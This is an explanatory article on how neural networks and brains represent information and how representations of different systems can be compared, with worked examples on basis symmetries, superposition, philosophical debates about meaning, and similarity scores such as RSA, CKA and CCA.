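# Sharing learned representations between neural networks, brains and other systems

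## Distributed representations and why they cannot simply be copied

A learned representation is the rule by which a trained system, such as an artificial neural network or a brain, assigns a pattern of internal activity to each input. A photograph of a dog produces one pattern in an image classifier, a different one in a second classifier and a third in the visual cortex of a person looking at it. The patterns can differ in every number even when all three systems tell dogs from cats equally well. Researchers who study shared representations try to determine when two patterns hold the same content and how one system can pass what it has learned to another.

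Some researchers want to compare minds. In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, for example, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) looked for a way to assess whether two neural systems represent things alike. Engineers would like to reuse parts of one trained model inside another, which could avoid learning the same thing twice. Others want to read a model's internal representations, but a language model turns words into long lists of numbers that nobody can easily decode, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains.

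In this research, "alignment" means the degree to which two systems' representations correspond, or the act of bringing them into correspondence. AI safety researchers also use the word in a different sense, to mean making an AI system act on human values.

### Units, layers and activation vectors

An artificial neural network consists of simple computing elements, called units or neurons, arranged in a series of layers. Each unit multiplies the activities of the units in the previous layer by adjustable numbers called weights, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. In most layers, the unit then applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. A common one, ReLU, replaces a negative sum with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. Training adjusts the weights and biases. After training they stay fixed, while the activities change with every input.

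An activation vector is the activity of every unit in one layer for one input. For a layer of d units, it is a list of d numbers, or equivalently a point in a d-dimensional activation space. An activation vector that represents a whole word, text or image is called an embedding.

The most direct way to represent many things is to give each its own unit. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) called this a local representation and contrasted it with a less familiar scheme, distributed representation, in which each item is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in the patterns of many items. Ten on-off units can represent ten items under the local scheme, but have 1,024 patterns available under the distributed one.

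"Grandmother cell" is neuroscientists' joke name for a brain cell that would respond to one person and nothing else. The best-known candidate was the "Jennifer Aniston neuron", but Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* that it also responded to pictures of Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*.

Besides being economical, distributed codes help a network generalize. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. Learning changes the weights leading out of the units active for "chimpanzee". If the pattern for "gorilla" is similar, the network now also rates it more likely that gorillas like onions. In a local code, the chimpanzee's unit has its own weights, and changing them doesn't affect the gorilla's, so generalization needs an extra mechanism. The drawback of distributed codes is that learning about one item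 can disturb what the network knows about an unrelated one, which is called interference. Hinton and colleagues thought distributed codes were compatible with the specialization of brain regions. They expected separate modules for very different kinds of content, with a distributed code inside each module.

The generalization from chimpanzees to gorillas depends on the overlap between two patterns. Which particular units carry the patterns makes no difference to it.

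### Features and superposition

A distributed pattern looks like noise to anyone who inspects it unit by unit. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, popularized a more useful description, in terms of features: properties of the input, such as "this text is a question" or "this picture contains a dog". On their account each feature i has a direction in activation space, a vector Wᵢ, and the activation vector is the sum

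h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

where xᵢ is the strength with which feature i is present. Word embeddings supply the famous case. The vector for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", lands near the vector for "queen", as though one fixed step led from male to female. A later layer can pick out such a feature in a single operation, because a unit's weighted sum amounts to a measurement along one direction.

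The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks encode features as directions, and the evidence for it is mixed. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings, solved 75% of the analogies in one test, such as "man is to king as woman is to queen", but under 30% in a larger test. Some language models represent the days of the week as a circle, which a single direction cannot capture.

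What researchers find in a representation also depends on which feature they look for. Nanda and colleagues trained a GPT model on records of Othello games and then fitted probes, simple classifiers that read one property from activation vectors. A linear probe for black against white discs reached only 62–75% accuracy, while one for "my disc" against "your disc" reached 99%. The activations did encode the discs linearly, but as "mine" and "yours" rather than as black and white, which the experimenters had tried first.

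Directions also allow a layer to hold more features than it has units. Elhage and colleagues named this superposition, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate it with three features, red, green and blue, and two units. Red has the direction (1, 0), green (−0.5, 0.87) and blue (−0.5, −0.87), giving three arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart.

To read a feature back, one takes the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's arrow, multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Pure red produces the activation vector (1, 0), which gives readings of 1 for red and −0.5 each for green and blue. A ReLU turns the negative readings into zeros, so only red remains. Red and green together produce (0.5, 0.87), which gives readings of 0.5 for red, 0.5 for green and −1 for blue. After the ReLU, red and green remain at half strength.

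When all three colours are present, different mixtures can have the same vector. White, which is full red, green and blue, comes out as (0, 0), the same as black. A dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon pink with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3) both come out as (1/3, 0), so no later layer can distinguish them. If at most two colours are present, every mixture has its own vector. Superposition generally relies on this kind of sparsity, where few features are active for any one input.

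Elhage and colleagues observed superposition in small networks that had to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network represented the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it represented four, as two pairs of opposite vectors, and at 90% it represented all five, arranged in a pentagon.

Larger layers can store far more features. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) considered m features of which at most k are active at once. They proved that on the order of k² log m units are enough to recover each feature approximately with a weighted sum of the units' activations. For a fixed k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of units.

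### The same function from different activity

In the colour example, red doesn't have to be at (1, 0). Rotating the three arrows together until red points to (0.6, 0.8) doesn't change the dot products between them, so every reading stays the same. One network could use the original arrows and another the rotated ones, and they would agree on every colour even though their units' activity was quite different.

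A network small enough to check by hand illustrates the consequences. Network A has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden units, one output and no nonlinearity. The first hidden unit computes 2x₁ and the second passes on x₂. The output is twice the first unit's activity plus the second's, so A computes 4x₁ + x₂.

Rotating the hidden layer by about 53 degrees turns any pair (a, b) into (0.6a − 0.8b, 0.8a + 0.6b). Network B has this rotation built into its first layer of weights, so its hidden units compute 1.2x₁ − 0.8x₂ and 1.6x₁ + 0.6x₂. The output weights, which were 2 and 1 in A, become 0.4 and 2.2 in B. These undo the rotation, so the output is still 4x₁ + x₂.

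| Input | Hidden activity in A | Hidden activity in B | Output of A and of B | Output of B with A's hidden activity pasted in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | (10, 5) | (2, 11) | 25 | 15 |
| (5, 0) | (10, 0) | (6, 8) | 20 | 4 |
| (0, 10) | (0, 10) | (−8, 6) | 10 | 22 |

The two networks give the same answer to every input, but both hidden activities differ on each one. The last column shows the result of copying A's hidden activities into B. B's output weights fit B's own hidden layer, so they turn A's activities into wrong answers. A also has a local code, with one hidden unit for each input, while B has a distributed code, and nobody could discover this difference from the outputs.

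The general argument takes one line. Let W₁ and b₁ be the weights and biases into the hidden layer, W₂ the weights out of it, and M any invertible matrix. Replace the hidden vector h by Mh, which means replacing W₁ by MW₁ and b₁ by Mb₁, and replace W₂ by W₂M⁻¹. Then

W₂M⁻¹(MW₁x + Mb₁) = W₂(W₁x + b₁)

and the network's function has not changed. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, give this as the basic case of a large family of such symmetries. M need not be a rotation; stretching and shearing work as well. Elhage and colleagues had used the same argument to explain why single coordinates of a word embedding carry no special meaning. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, draw the strict conclusion: any quantity that changes when one rewrites the weights in this way belongs to that particular set of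 weights and is no property of the model's function. The usual working rule, which Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) repeats, is that comparing activation vectors from separate networks directly makes no sense.

### What nonlinearities rule out

The example left out nonlinearities. If both networks apply a ReLU to their hidden units, the input (0, 10) no longer produces the same output in each. In A, the hidden vector (0, 10) has no negative entry, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged and the output is still 10. In B, the ReLU turns (−8, 6) into (0, 6), and the output becomes 13.2. ReLU acts on each unit separately, so the output depends on which directions in activation space coincide with single units.

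Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which changes of basis can pass through each common nonlinearity. If a layer has no nonlinearity, any invertible matrix works. In a ReLU layer, the units can be reordered and each can be rescaled by a positive factor. With a sigmoid, which maps each sum into the range from 0 to 1, the units can only be reordered.

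They also tested this on a small image classifier with about 87% accuracy. They transformed the weights just before a ReLU, froze the network up to that point and retrained the later layers for 50 epochs (passes through the data). Retraining recovered much more of the lost accuracy when the units had been reshuffled and rescaled than when they had been randomly rotated.

Large language models keep much of this freedom because a lot of their information passes through parts with no such nonlinearity. Most of them are transformers, in which a vector called the residual stream passes from block to block. Each block takes in the stream through one weight matrix and adds its result back through another. *SliceGPT* (2024), a method for compressing these models, relies on the fact that rotating the stream with any orthogonal matrix (one that preserves lengths and angles) doesn't change the output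 if the weights are adjusted to match.

*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this symmetry holds because the incoming weights cancel the rotation before the block's nonlinearity and the outgoing weights restore it afterwards. LayerNorm, a step in some transformers, breaks the symmetry because it subtracts the average of all the entries, which singles out one direction. *SliceGPT* first converts such models to RMSNorm, a related step that commutes with rotations.

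Separately trained networks seldom match as exactly as A and B do. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) reports on 20 pairs of networks that had different training histories but shared a final stretch of training. Average accuracy ended at 98.6% for one history and 98.5% for the other, but a measure of the difference between their internal representations stayed clearly above zero. The networks in each pair also disagreed on 2.74% of predictions. If they had differed only by a change of basis, all their predictions would have matched, so they had also learned slightly different functions.

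Superposition also makes representations vary between networks. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) trained pairs of toy networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They found that the networks mixed the same features across their units in different ways, which also lowers some similarity scores.

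### Activity, content and skill

Sharing what a network has learned can mean sharing its raw activity, the content that the activity carries, or the skill stored in its weights. Raw activity is a list of numbers, such as (10, 5) in network A. It is easy to record, but as the table shows, network B cannot use it directly.

The content is what those numbers represent inside their own network, in this case that both inputs equal 5. B represents the same content with the numbers (2, 11). Moving content between the networks therefore requires a map from one activation space to the other. Here the map is the known rotation, and applying it to A's activity before pasting it into B gives the correct output, 25. If two networks were trained independently, nobody knows the map in advance, and an exact one may not exist.

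A network's skill is its ability to produce the right output for any input, including inputs it has never received. Hinton and colleagues stressed that in a distributed memory, inactive patterns "do not exist anywhere". The network can re-create them from its weights, but each weight helps to store many patterns, so no single place holds a particular memory. A recording of the activity for one input therefore contains very little of the skill.

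Copying only some of the weights causes the same problem as copying activity. Attaching B's output weights to A's hidden layer produces 15 for the input (5, 5), the same wrong answer as before. Copying every weight into a network of identical design works, because the copy then uses the same basis as the original.

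## When two representations count as the same

Networks A and B represent the same content with different numbers, and a rotation converts one set into the other. Separately trained systems usually differ by more than a rotation. Anyone who calls two of their representations "the same" has to decide which differences to ignore, and the usual choices can be roughly ordered from strict to loose.

| Standard of sameness | What it preserves | What it ignores |
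|---|---|---|
| Identical units | The activity of every unit | Nothing |
| Reordering of units | What each single unit responds to | The numbering of the units |
| Rotation | Lengths, angles and distances | What single units respond to |
| Any invertible linear map | Everything a weighted sum can read | Distances and angles |
| Any invertible map | Which inputs have different activation vectors | How the vectors are arranged |
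| Equal usable information | How well a given reader can do a given task | Whatever that reader cannot use or does not need |

### From single units to geometry

In practice, only a copy of a network meets the first standard. The second ignores the numbering of units, which is arbitrary, so unit 7 in one network may correspond to unit 212 in another. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) uses a slightly looser version called strong alignment, in which each unit of one network must match one unit of the other, but matching ReLU units may differ by a scale factor. This standard suits neuroscientists who care about single cells. For instance, many cells in the first visual area of the brain respond to fine stripes at a particular angle, and so do single units in the early layers of image classifiers.

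Under the rotation standard, only the geometry of the vectors matters, not the values of individual units. A's hidden vectors for the three inputs in the earlier table are 5, 11.2 and 14.1 apart, and so are B's. *The topology and geometry of neural representations* (Lin and Kriegeskorte, 2024) describes a table of such distances as a summary that "abstracts from the roles of individual neurons" and shows how well the brain can tell stimuli apart. Such comparisons usually also ignore shifts of all the points together and uniform changes of scale.

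A general linear map can stretch and shear the space, so it can change distances. The same quantities can still be computed as weighted sums, because new weights can cancel the map, just as B's output weights cancel the rotation. Yamins and Nayebi call two representations weakly aligned if they agree up to a linear map and a constant shift. They prove that weak alignment implies strong alignment under certain conditions, including that the task is hard enough.

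An arbitrary invertible map guarantees only that inputs with different vectors still have different vectors afterwards. Lin and Kriegeskorte study the topology of representations, which is roughly how their points connect, regardless of the exact distances. Requiring two representations to have the same topology is stricter than requiring an invertible map between them, but looser than requiring the same geometry.

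### Information that a reader can use

The last standard in the table depends on a reader, meaning anything that takes in activation vectors and produces an answer, such as a probe or the later layers of a network. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, define it with a quantity that Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020. Let Z be the representation, Y the property to predict and V a family of readers, for example all linear ones. Each reader assigns probabilities to the possible answers, and its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one. H_V(Y | Z) is the lowest average penalty that readers in V can reach when they have Z, and H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest they can reach without it. The usable information is the difference:

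I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | Z)

Two representations are functionally similar for a task if neither adds any usable information to the other. One has to check both directions because a layer's output can be computed from its input, but the input can't be recovered from the output if the layer discards information.

Whether two representations count as the same depends on the task as well as the reader. Almudévar and Ortega prove that if two representations are similar for a detailed task, they are also similar for any coarser task derived from it. For example, if they contain the same information about the breeds of dogs and cats, they also contain the same information about which animals are dogs. The reverse need not hold, because one network may have discarded the breed. The most detailed task is to reconstruct the whole input. If two representations are similar for this task with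 unrestricted readers, they contain exactly the same information about the input, which for ordinary networks means that there is an invertible map between them.

### Amplified and scrambled codes

Suppose someone multiplies the activity of A's second hidden unit by 100 and divides its output weight by 100, which leaves the output unchanged. The three hidden vectors are now (10, 500), (10, 0) and (0, 1000). The first vector is 500 from the second and 500.1 from the third, and the second and third are 1,000 apart. Before the change, the first vector was much closer to the second than to the third. Now it is almost equally far from both, because the first unit contributes almost nothing to the distances.

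The network with the amplified unit has the same representation as before by the linear standard, but a different one by the rotation standard. It also passes strong alignment, which lets each unit have its own scale factor. The standards therefore aren't perfectly ordered by strictness, since a test of single units can miss a difference that a test of geometry detects. Which standard is useful depends on how the representation is used. Later layers with adjustable weights can undo the amplification, but a system that looks up the nearest stored example can't. If every unit carries a fixed amount of noise, the amplification also makes that unit far more reliable than its neighbour.

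A scrambled code raises the opposite problem, because it can keep all the information yet make it unusable to a simple reader. Suppose a unit represents the size of a disc, from 1 to 8, by an activity of the same value. A second system represents the four small sizes by activities of 1, 4, 5 and 8 and the four large sizes by 2, 3, 6 and 7. The map between the two codes is invertible, so they carry the same information. Now suppose that all sizes are equally common and that a simple linear reader has to report whether a disc is large. It multiplies the activity by a weight, adds a constant and converts the result into a probability. It can extract the full 1 bit from the first code. In the second code, small and large discs have the same average activity, 4.5, so the reader can do no better than output a probability of 50% every time, and the usable information is zero. A reader with an eight-entry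 lookup table gets 1 bit from either code.

So the two codes meet the invertible-map standard but not the usable-information standard for linear readers, although the table lists the second as looser. Almudévar and Ortega conclude more generally that representations that look different to a restricted reader may be identical to a more flexible one. If the reader had no limits, a well-encrypted text would count as the same representation as the original.

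### Whether meaning can be a position

Philosophers had encountered a similar difficulty. Paul Churchland argued that a concept is a point or region in the space of a brain's possible activity patterns, and that concepts are similar in meaning when they lie close together. This view became known as state-space semantics. As evidence for it, Laakso and Cottrell note that people largely agree on which things are similar, and that they recognize a word faster after seeing a related one.

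Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected in a book of 1992, *Holism*, which Laakso and Cottrell quote. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. On Churchland's view, two concepts are similar if they occupy similar positions in the same state space.
2. Two people have the same state space only if its dimensions are the same.
3. Dimensions are the same only if they stand for the same property, such as redness or size.
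4. Matching the dimensions therefore requires a prior account of when states of two minds have the same meaning, which is what the theory was supposed to provide.

If the argument works, it creates a problem for anyone who thinks a concept's meaning depends on its relations to other concepts. Goldstone and Rogosky (2002), in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, give the example of John, who believes that mushrooms grow from seeds, and Joan, who knows that they grow from spores. Because their networks of concepts differ, it is hard on this view to say that both have a concept of a mushroom, or even that John's is less well informed.

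Laakso and Cottrell agreed that relations determine meaning but denied that the dimensions have to match. They proposed that two points in different spaces represent the same thing if they have the same distances to the other points in their own space. To compare two networks, they gave both the same inputs, computed the distance between every pair of hidden vectors within each network, and correlated the two lists of distances. The networks can have different numbers of units. By this measure, A and B score a perfect 1, while A and its amplified version score 0.75.

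### Networks with different senses

Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each sample was described by the intensity of light at a series of wavelengths. They encoded the samples in four ways for different networks, and compared these encodings to the sensory systems of different species. The first encoding used 12 decimal numbers, the second converted these to 96 binary digits, and the third spread each number over five units. The fourth used only the three digits of the sample's position in the list, which gave some information about colour because the list was sorted by colour.

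Five networks were trained on each form of input, all with three hidden units. Correlations between networks trained on the same form were above 0.87. Correlations between networks trained on different forms were above 0.8 among the first three forms, and somewhat lower when one of the two networks was trained on list positions.

A second experiment used networks with 1 to 10 hidden units. Networks with one or two failed to learn the task, but those with three or more had nearly the same distances between representations, with an average correlation of 0.934 for each of the two kinds of input tested. The correlation with the raw inputs was only 0.23 for light readings and 0.33 for list positions, so the networks hadn't simply copied the input.

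The results are strong evidence that the number of units makes little difference, but weaker evidence about the effect of different senses. The decimal and five-unit inputs were almost perfectly correlated before any training, and the binary inputs had a correlation of about 0.6 with both, so these "species" already had similar senses. The list positions were the hard test, and in the second experiment networks trained on them correlated at only about 0.3 with networks trained on light. Laakso and Cottrell attributed this to shorter training. All the networks also learned the same five labels, which probably explains part of the agreement, since any network that sorts the samples correctly has to keep the five groups apart.

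Churchland called Laakso and Cottrell's work a decisive answer. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that it addressed a different question. Each dimension of a neural space is the activity of one neuron, while each dimension of a semantic space is a property that the thinker attributes to things, such as hardness. Fodor and Lepore were asking how people with different beliefs could share a concept, whereas Laakso and Cottrell's method concerned how creatures with different numbers of neurons could be in similar brain states. Fodor and Lepore denied that the method settled even the question about brain states, because adding neurons to a brain can change what a given pattern of activity does.

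They illustrated this with two people who agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are. One of them also thinks that rocks are alive, more so than turtles. Their concepts of a rock match on every dimension they share, yet seem quite different. This is a problem for methods that compare only shared dimensions. Laakso and Cottrell's measure uses all the dimensions, so a belief that moved rocks closer to animals would lower the score. But the measure doesn't specify how low the score can go before the two people no longer share the concept, and Fodor and Lepore saw no principled way to decide.

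They also doubted that similarity could replace sameness. A comatose patient on their deathbed is in a state similar to death, but isn't dead. Someone who wants a diamond may not want a very good imitation. Things can be similar in one respect and differ in the respect that matters, and you can't tell from a single correlation which respects it covers.

### What a state is about

Laakso and Cottrell knew which points to compare because they had presented the same colour sample to both networks. Churchland conceded in *Neurophilosophy at Work* (2007) that the method therefore relied on links to the outside world. He wanted an account of meaning without such links, so he proposed matching by shape alone. Suppose two networks each recognize four families by their faces, and each network represents a family's typical face as a point in its activation space. In each network, the four points form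 an irregular tetrahedron. One removes the labels, lays the longest edge of one tetrahedron along the longest edge of the other and turns it until the corners coincide, trying the mirror image as well. An irregular shape fits in only one way, so the fit shows which points correspond. If the shapes differ slightly, the points matched by the best fit are similar in meaning rather than identical.

A symmetrical shape can be matched to itself in more than one way. This creates the difficulty in a thought experiment about swapped colours that goes back to John Locke. One person's red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta lie at equal steps around a circle. In a second person, red and green have traded places, and so have cyan and magenta. The second circle is a mirror image of the first, so all the distances between hues are the same, and every standard that allows rotations and reflections counts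 the two circles as the same. A fixed reader would still give different results for them. If a surgeon could connect the second person's colour states to the part of the first person's brain that names colours, tomatoes would be called "green".

Shape alone doesn't determine which state goes with red, because six evenly spaced points fit onto themselves in 12 ways. To settle this, we can use the input and pair the state that tomatoes cause in the first person with the state they cause in the second. With this pairing, Laakso and Cottrell's measure gives a perfect score. It remains open whether tomatoes look the same to both people, a question Laakso and Cottrell set aside at the start, granting that "we may not be able to compare experiences". Churchland thought exact symmetry "spectacularly unlikely" in a trained network and compared it to a drawing of a bearded face that looks the same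 upside down.

Irregular shapes don't remove the problem entirely. If a network that recognizes four wines happened to have the same tetrahedron as the one for families, Churchland's procedure would match each family with a wine, because the distances don't indicate that one network deals with faces and the other with drinks. Neuroscientists face a related risk with representational similarity analysis, a popular method that also compares distances. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that wrong inferences about mechanism could explain why studies using this method disagree on how closely artificial networks resemble primate vision.

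The obvious remedy is to let a state's links to the input determine what it represents, as Laakso and Cottrell did in practice with their pairing. Fodor and Lepore had already objected to this too. They argued that if a state can represent red because red things cause it, then the concept of a dog can get its content from dogs in the same way, and its position in the space is no longer needed to explain that content.

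Churchland replied that the links depend on the structure of the space. No law of nature connects socks as such to a brain state. A child can respond reliably to socks only after learning how they differ from shoes, mittens and tea cosies, and that knowledge consists in the arrangement of the space. Goldstone and Rogosky reach a compatible conclusion from simulations in which a program matched the concepts of two systems. Relations within each system were enough to find matches, but the program did better when it also had some outside information about which concepts corresponded. This suggests that the links and the distances each provide information that the other lacks.

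Sensory links still don't settle what some thoughts are about. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, which Goldstone and Rogosky retell, a distant planet has a liquid that looks, feels and behaves like water but is chemically different. A person there and an exact double on Earth both think "water is wet". Their brain states, the distances between those states and the sensations that cause them are all the same, but on Putnam's view they are thinking about different liquids.

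## Measuring the similarity of representations

Laakso and Cottrell compared two networks by correlating the distances between activations in one with the corresponding distances in the other. Researchers have since proposed many other similarity scores, and *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys more than thirty. The scores differ mainly in which changes to a representation they ignore, so two networks can look identical by one score and unrelated by another.

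For example, a network might represent four animals with two units. The first unit's activity is 2 for cats and −2 for dogs, and the second unit's is 1 for adults and −1 for young animals. Another network has the same representation rotated by about 37 degrees. A third has the original representation with the second unit's activity multiplied by 4.

| Animal | Original | Rotated | Stretched |
|---|---|---|---|
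| Cat | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, 4) |
| Kitten | (2, −1) | (2.2, 0.4) | (2, −4) |
| Dog | (−2, 1) | (−2.2, −0.4) | (−2, 4) |
| Puppy | (−2, −1) | (−1, −2) | (−2, −4) |

In the formulas, X is a table of one system's activities, with a row for each item and a column for each unit. Y is the corresponding table for the other system, with the same items in the same order but possibly a different number of units. Most scores first subtract each unit's average activity, which is already zero here. Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped, and ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

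### Distances, inner products and neighbours

Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced representational similarity analysis (RSA) to neuroscience in 2008. It works like Laakso and Cottrell's measure but leaves the choice of dissimilarity open:

RSA(X, Y) = corr(D_X, D_Y)

where D_X lists the dissimilarity d(xᵢ, xⱼ) of every pair of rows of X. Researchers typically use Spearman's correlation, which replaces the numbers by their ranks, so that only the order of the dissimilarities counts.

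With ordinary (Euclidean) distances, the cat in the original network is 2 from the kitten, 4 from the dog and about 4.5 from the puppy. Rotation doesn't change these distances, so RSA is 1. In the stretched network, the cat is 8 from the kitten but still 4 from the dog, and RSA falls to 0.5.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues compared items by the Pearson correlation between their activity patterns, and this version of RSA can change under rotation. Pearson correlation subtracts each item's average over the units, which treats one direction differently from the others, as LayerNorm does. In the original network, the cat and the kitten both activate the first unit more than the second, so their correlation is 1. After the rotation, only the cat activates the second unit more, so the correlation becomes −1. RSA between the original and rotated networks is then −0.5 instead of 1, although this is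 an extreme case because there are only two units.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) for comparing neural networks. It starts from the inner product, or dot product, of every pair of items. These contain the same information as Euclidean distances once the data are centred. As *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) spells out, the squared distance between items a and b is K_aa + K_bb − 2K_ab, where K_ab is their inner product. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables of inner products, each read as one long list. For the linear version this simplifies to

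CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

For the original and stretched networks, the numerator is 16² + 16² = 512 and the denominator is √(16² + 4²) × √(16² + 64²) = 1,088, which gives a score of 0.47. Directions with high variance dominate the score. Species accounts for 80% of the variance in the original network, and age accounts for 80% in the stretched one.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score uses only the closest items. If N_X(i) is the set of the k nearest neighbours of item i in X, and n is the number of items, the score is the average share of neighbours that the two systems have in common:

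mNN(X, Y) = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

With k = 1, the cat's nearest neighbour is the kitten in the original network and the dog in the stretched one. The other three animals' nearest neighbours also change, so the score is 0. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves that unrelated representations would score k/(n − 1) on average, which is one third here, with n = 4 animals.

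### Fitting a map first

Other scores try to turn one representation into the other and measure what is left over. The Procrustes distance allows only rotations and reflections:

d(X, Y) = min over Q of ‖XQ − Y‖

where Q is any orthogonal matrix. Researchers often scale both tables to a norm of 1 first. The quantity 1 − d²/2 is then a similarity between 0 and 1, and it equals 0.8 for the original and stretched networks. Procrustes distance obeys the triangle inequality: if one network is close to a second and the second is close to a third, the first can't be far from the third. RSA and CKA offer no such guarantee, which makes them less suitable for sorting many models into clusters.

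Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the units in X and a weighted sum of the units in Y that correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for the next such pair, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until the smaller system has no directions left. With p units in the smaller system, the simplest score is the average

CCA(X, Y) = (ρ₁ + … + ρ_p) / p, where ρᵢ = corr(Xwᵢ, Yvᵢ)

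and wᵢ and vᵢ are the weights of the i-th pair. Stretching a unit only changes the weights, so the score stays at 1.

Linear predictivity is the share of the variance in Y that a linear map from X can predict:

R²(X → Y) = 1 − min over B of ‖Y − XB‖² / ‖Y‖²

where B is any matrix. This score has a direction. The original network predicts a network that represents only species perfectly, but the species-only network predicts just 80% of the variance in the original. If the target is the stretched network, that drops to 20%, because age now accounts for most of the variance.

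Soft matching pairs up single units without mixing them. Shah and Khosla (2025), in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, use a version that amounts to

S(X, Y) = max over P of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ corr(unit i of X, unit j of Y)

where Pᵢⱼ is the share of the matching that goes to units i and j, and every unit within a system receives an equal total share. If the systems have the same number of units, the best solution is a one-to-one pairing. Otherwise a unit can divide its share among several partners. The best pairs in the original and rotated networks correlate at 0.94 and 0.55, for a score of 0.75. Stretching a unit doesn't affect its correlations, so the stretched network scores 1.

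| Score | Ignores reordering of units | Ignores rotation | Ignores uniform rescaling | Ignores any invertible linear map | Original and rotated | Original and stretched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA (Euclidean, ranks) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 1 | 0.5 |
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 1 | 0.47 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours (k = 1) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 1 | 0 |
| Procrustes similarity (norms set to 1) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 1 | 0.8 |
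| CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Linear predictivity | Yes | Yes | Yes | In the predicting system only | 1 | 1 |
| Soft matching (correlations) | Yes | No | Yes | No | 0.75 | 1 |

Yamins and Nayebi prove that a linear CKA close to 1 implies high Procrustes similarity and high linear predictivity. The converse fails, since the stretched network has perfect predictivity but a CKA of 0.47.

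### Scale, items and use

A single change to the network produced scores from 0 to 1 in the last column, so a score of 0.8 means little until one knows what else would score 0.8. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) reports comparison scores for speech. Phoneticians can place vowels on a plane by the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, which gives a layout that doesn't depend on any model. The paper uses RSA to compare this layout with 27 representations in fifteen languages. Pre-trained speech and audio models had a median score of 0.90, but spectral features that involve no learning reached 0.85. Networks with random weights reached 0.50, and a model trained on images reached 0.33.

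Without a known layout, one can still estimate the score that chance would produce. Gröger and colleagues shuffle the items of one system many times, which destroys any real correspondence with the other, and count only the part of the original score that exceeds nearly all of the shuffled scores. This correction matters because wide layers and searches over many layers raise some scores even for unrelated networks.

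Scores also depend on which items are tested. An experimenter who tested only adult animals would miss the stretched age unit, because its activity would be the same for every item. Khaous and Wisniewski measured how large this effect can be. In their study, pre-trained models matched the vowel layout better than spectral features did, by a gap of 0.0545. Two analysts who each picked five vowels at random would report gaps that differ by 0.146 on average. The number of vowels did not measurably change the average gap.

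Coarser categories favoured weak models. When Khaous and Wisniewski merged 28 English vowel categories into 12, scores rose by 0.12 for the six weakest representations and by only 0.03 for the six strongest. These figures come from one kind of data, and the evidence about choosing vowels comes only from English, but someone has to choose the items for every score in the table.

Even a perfect similarity score doesn't show that two networks use what they share. Network A from the earlier example computes 4x₁ + x₂. Changing its output weights from 2 and 1 to 0 and 1 leaves all the hidden activities the same, so every score comparing the hidden layer before and after the change is perfect. But the changed network computes x₂ and no longer uses x₁. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) analysed linear networks with two layers, simulated nonlinear ones, and found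 that networks can have similar representations and different functions, or the same function and different representations. But networks that tolerate noise in their weights must use representations specific to the task.

Almudévar and Ortega seem to contradict half of this. In their experiments, as the similarity of two representations approached 1, it became practically certain that both supported nearly the same accuracy. But they measure what a suitable reader could extract from each representation, while Braun and colleagues look at what each network does with its existing output weights. They agree with the other half, since they often found equal accuracy despite low similarity.

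In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained small image classifiers to recognize handwritten digits, and gave half of them an extra training objective that pushed units to specialize in single digits. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. Average CKA was 0.976 both among ordinary networks and between ordinary and specialized ones, and RSA was 0.958 and 0.961 respectively. Yet the specialized networks relied more on separate pathways for each digit, and their accuracy on strongly blurred images was 28%, compared with 32% for the ordinary networks.

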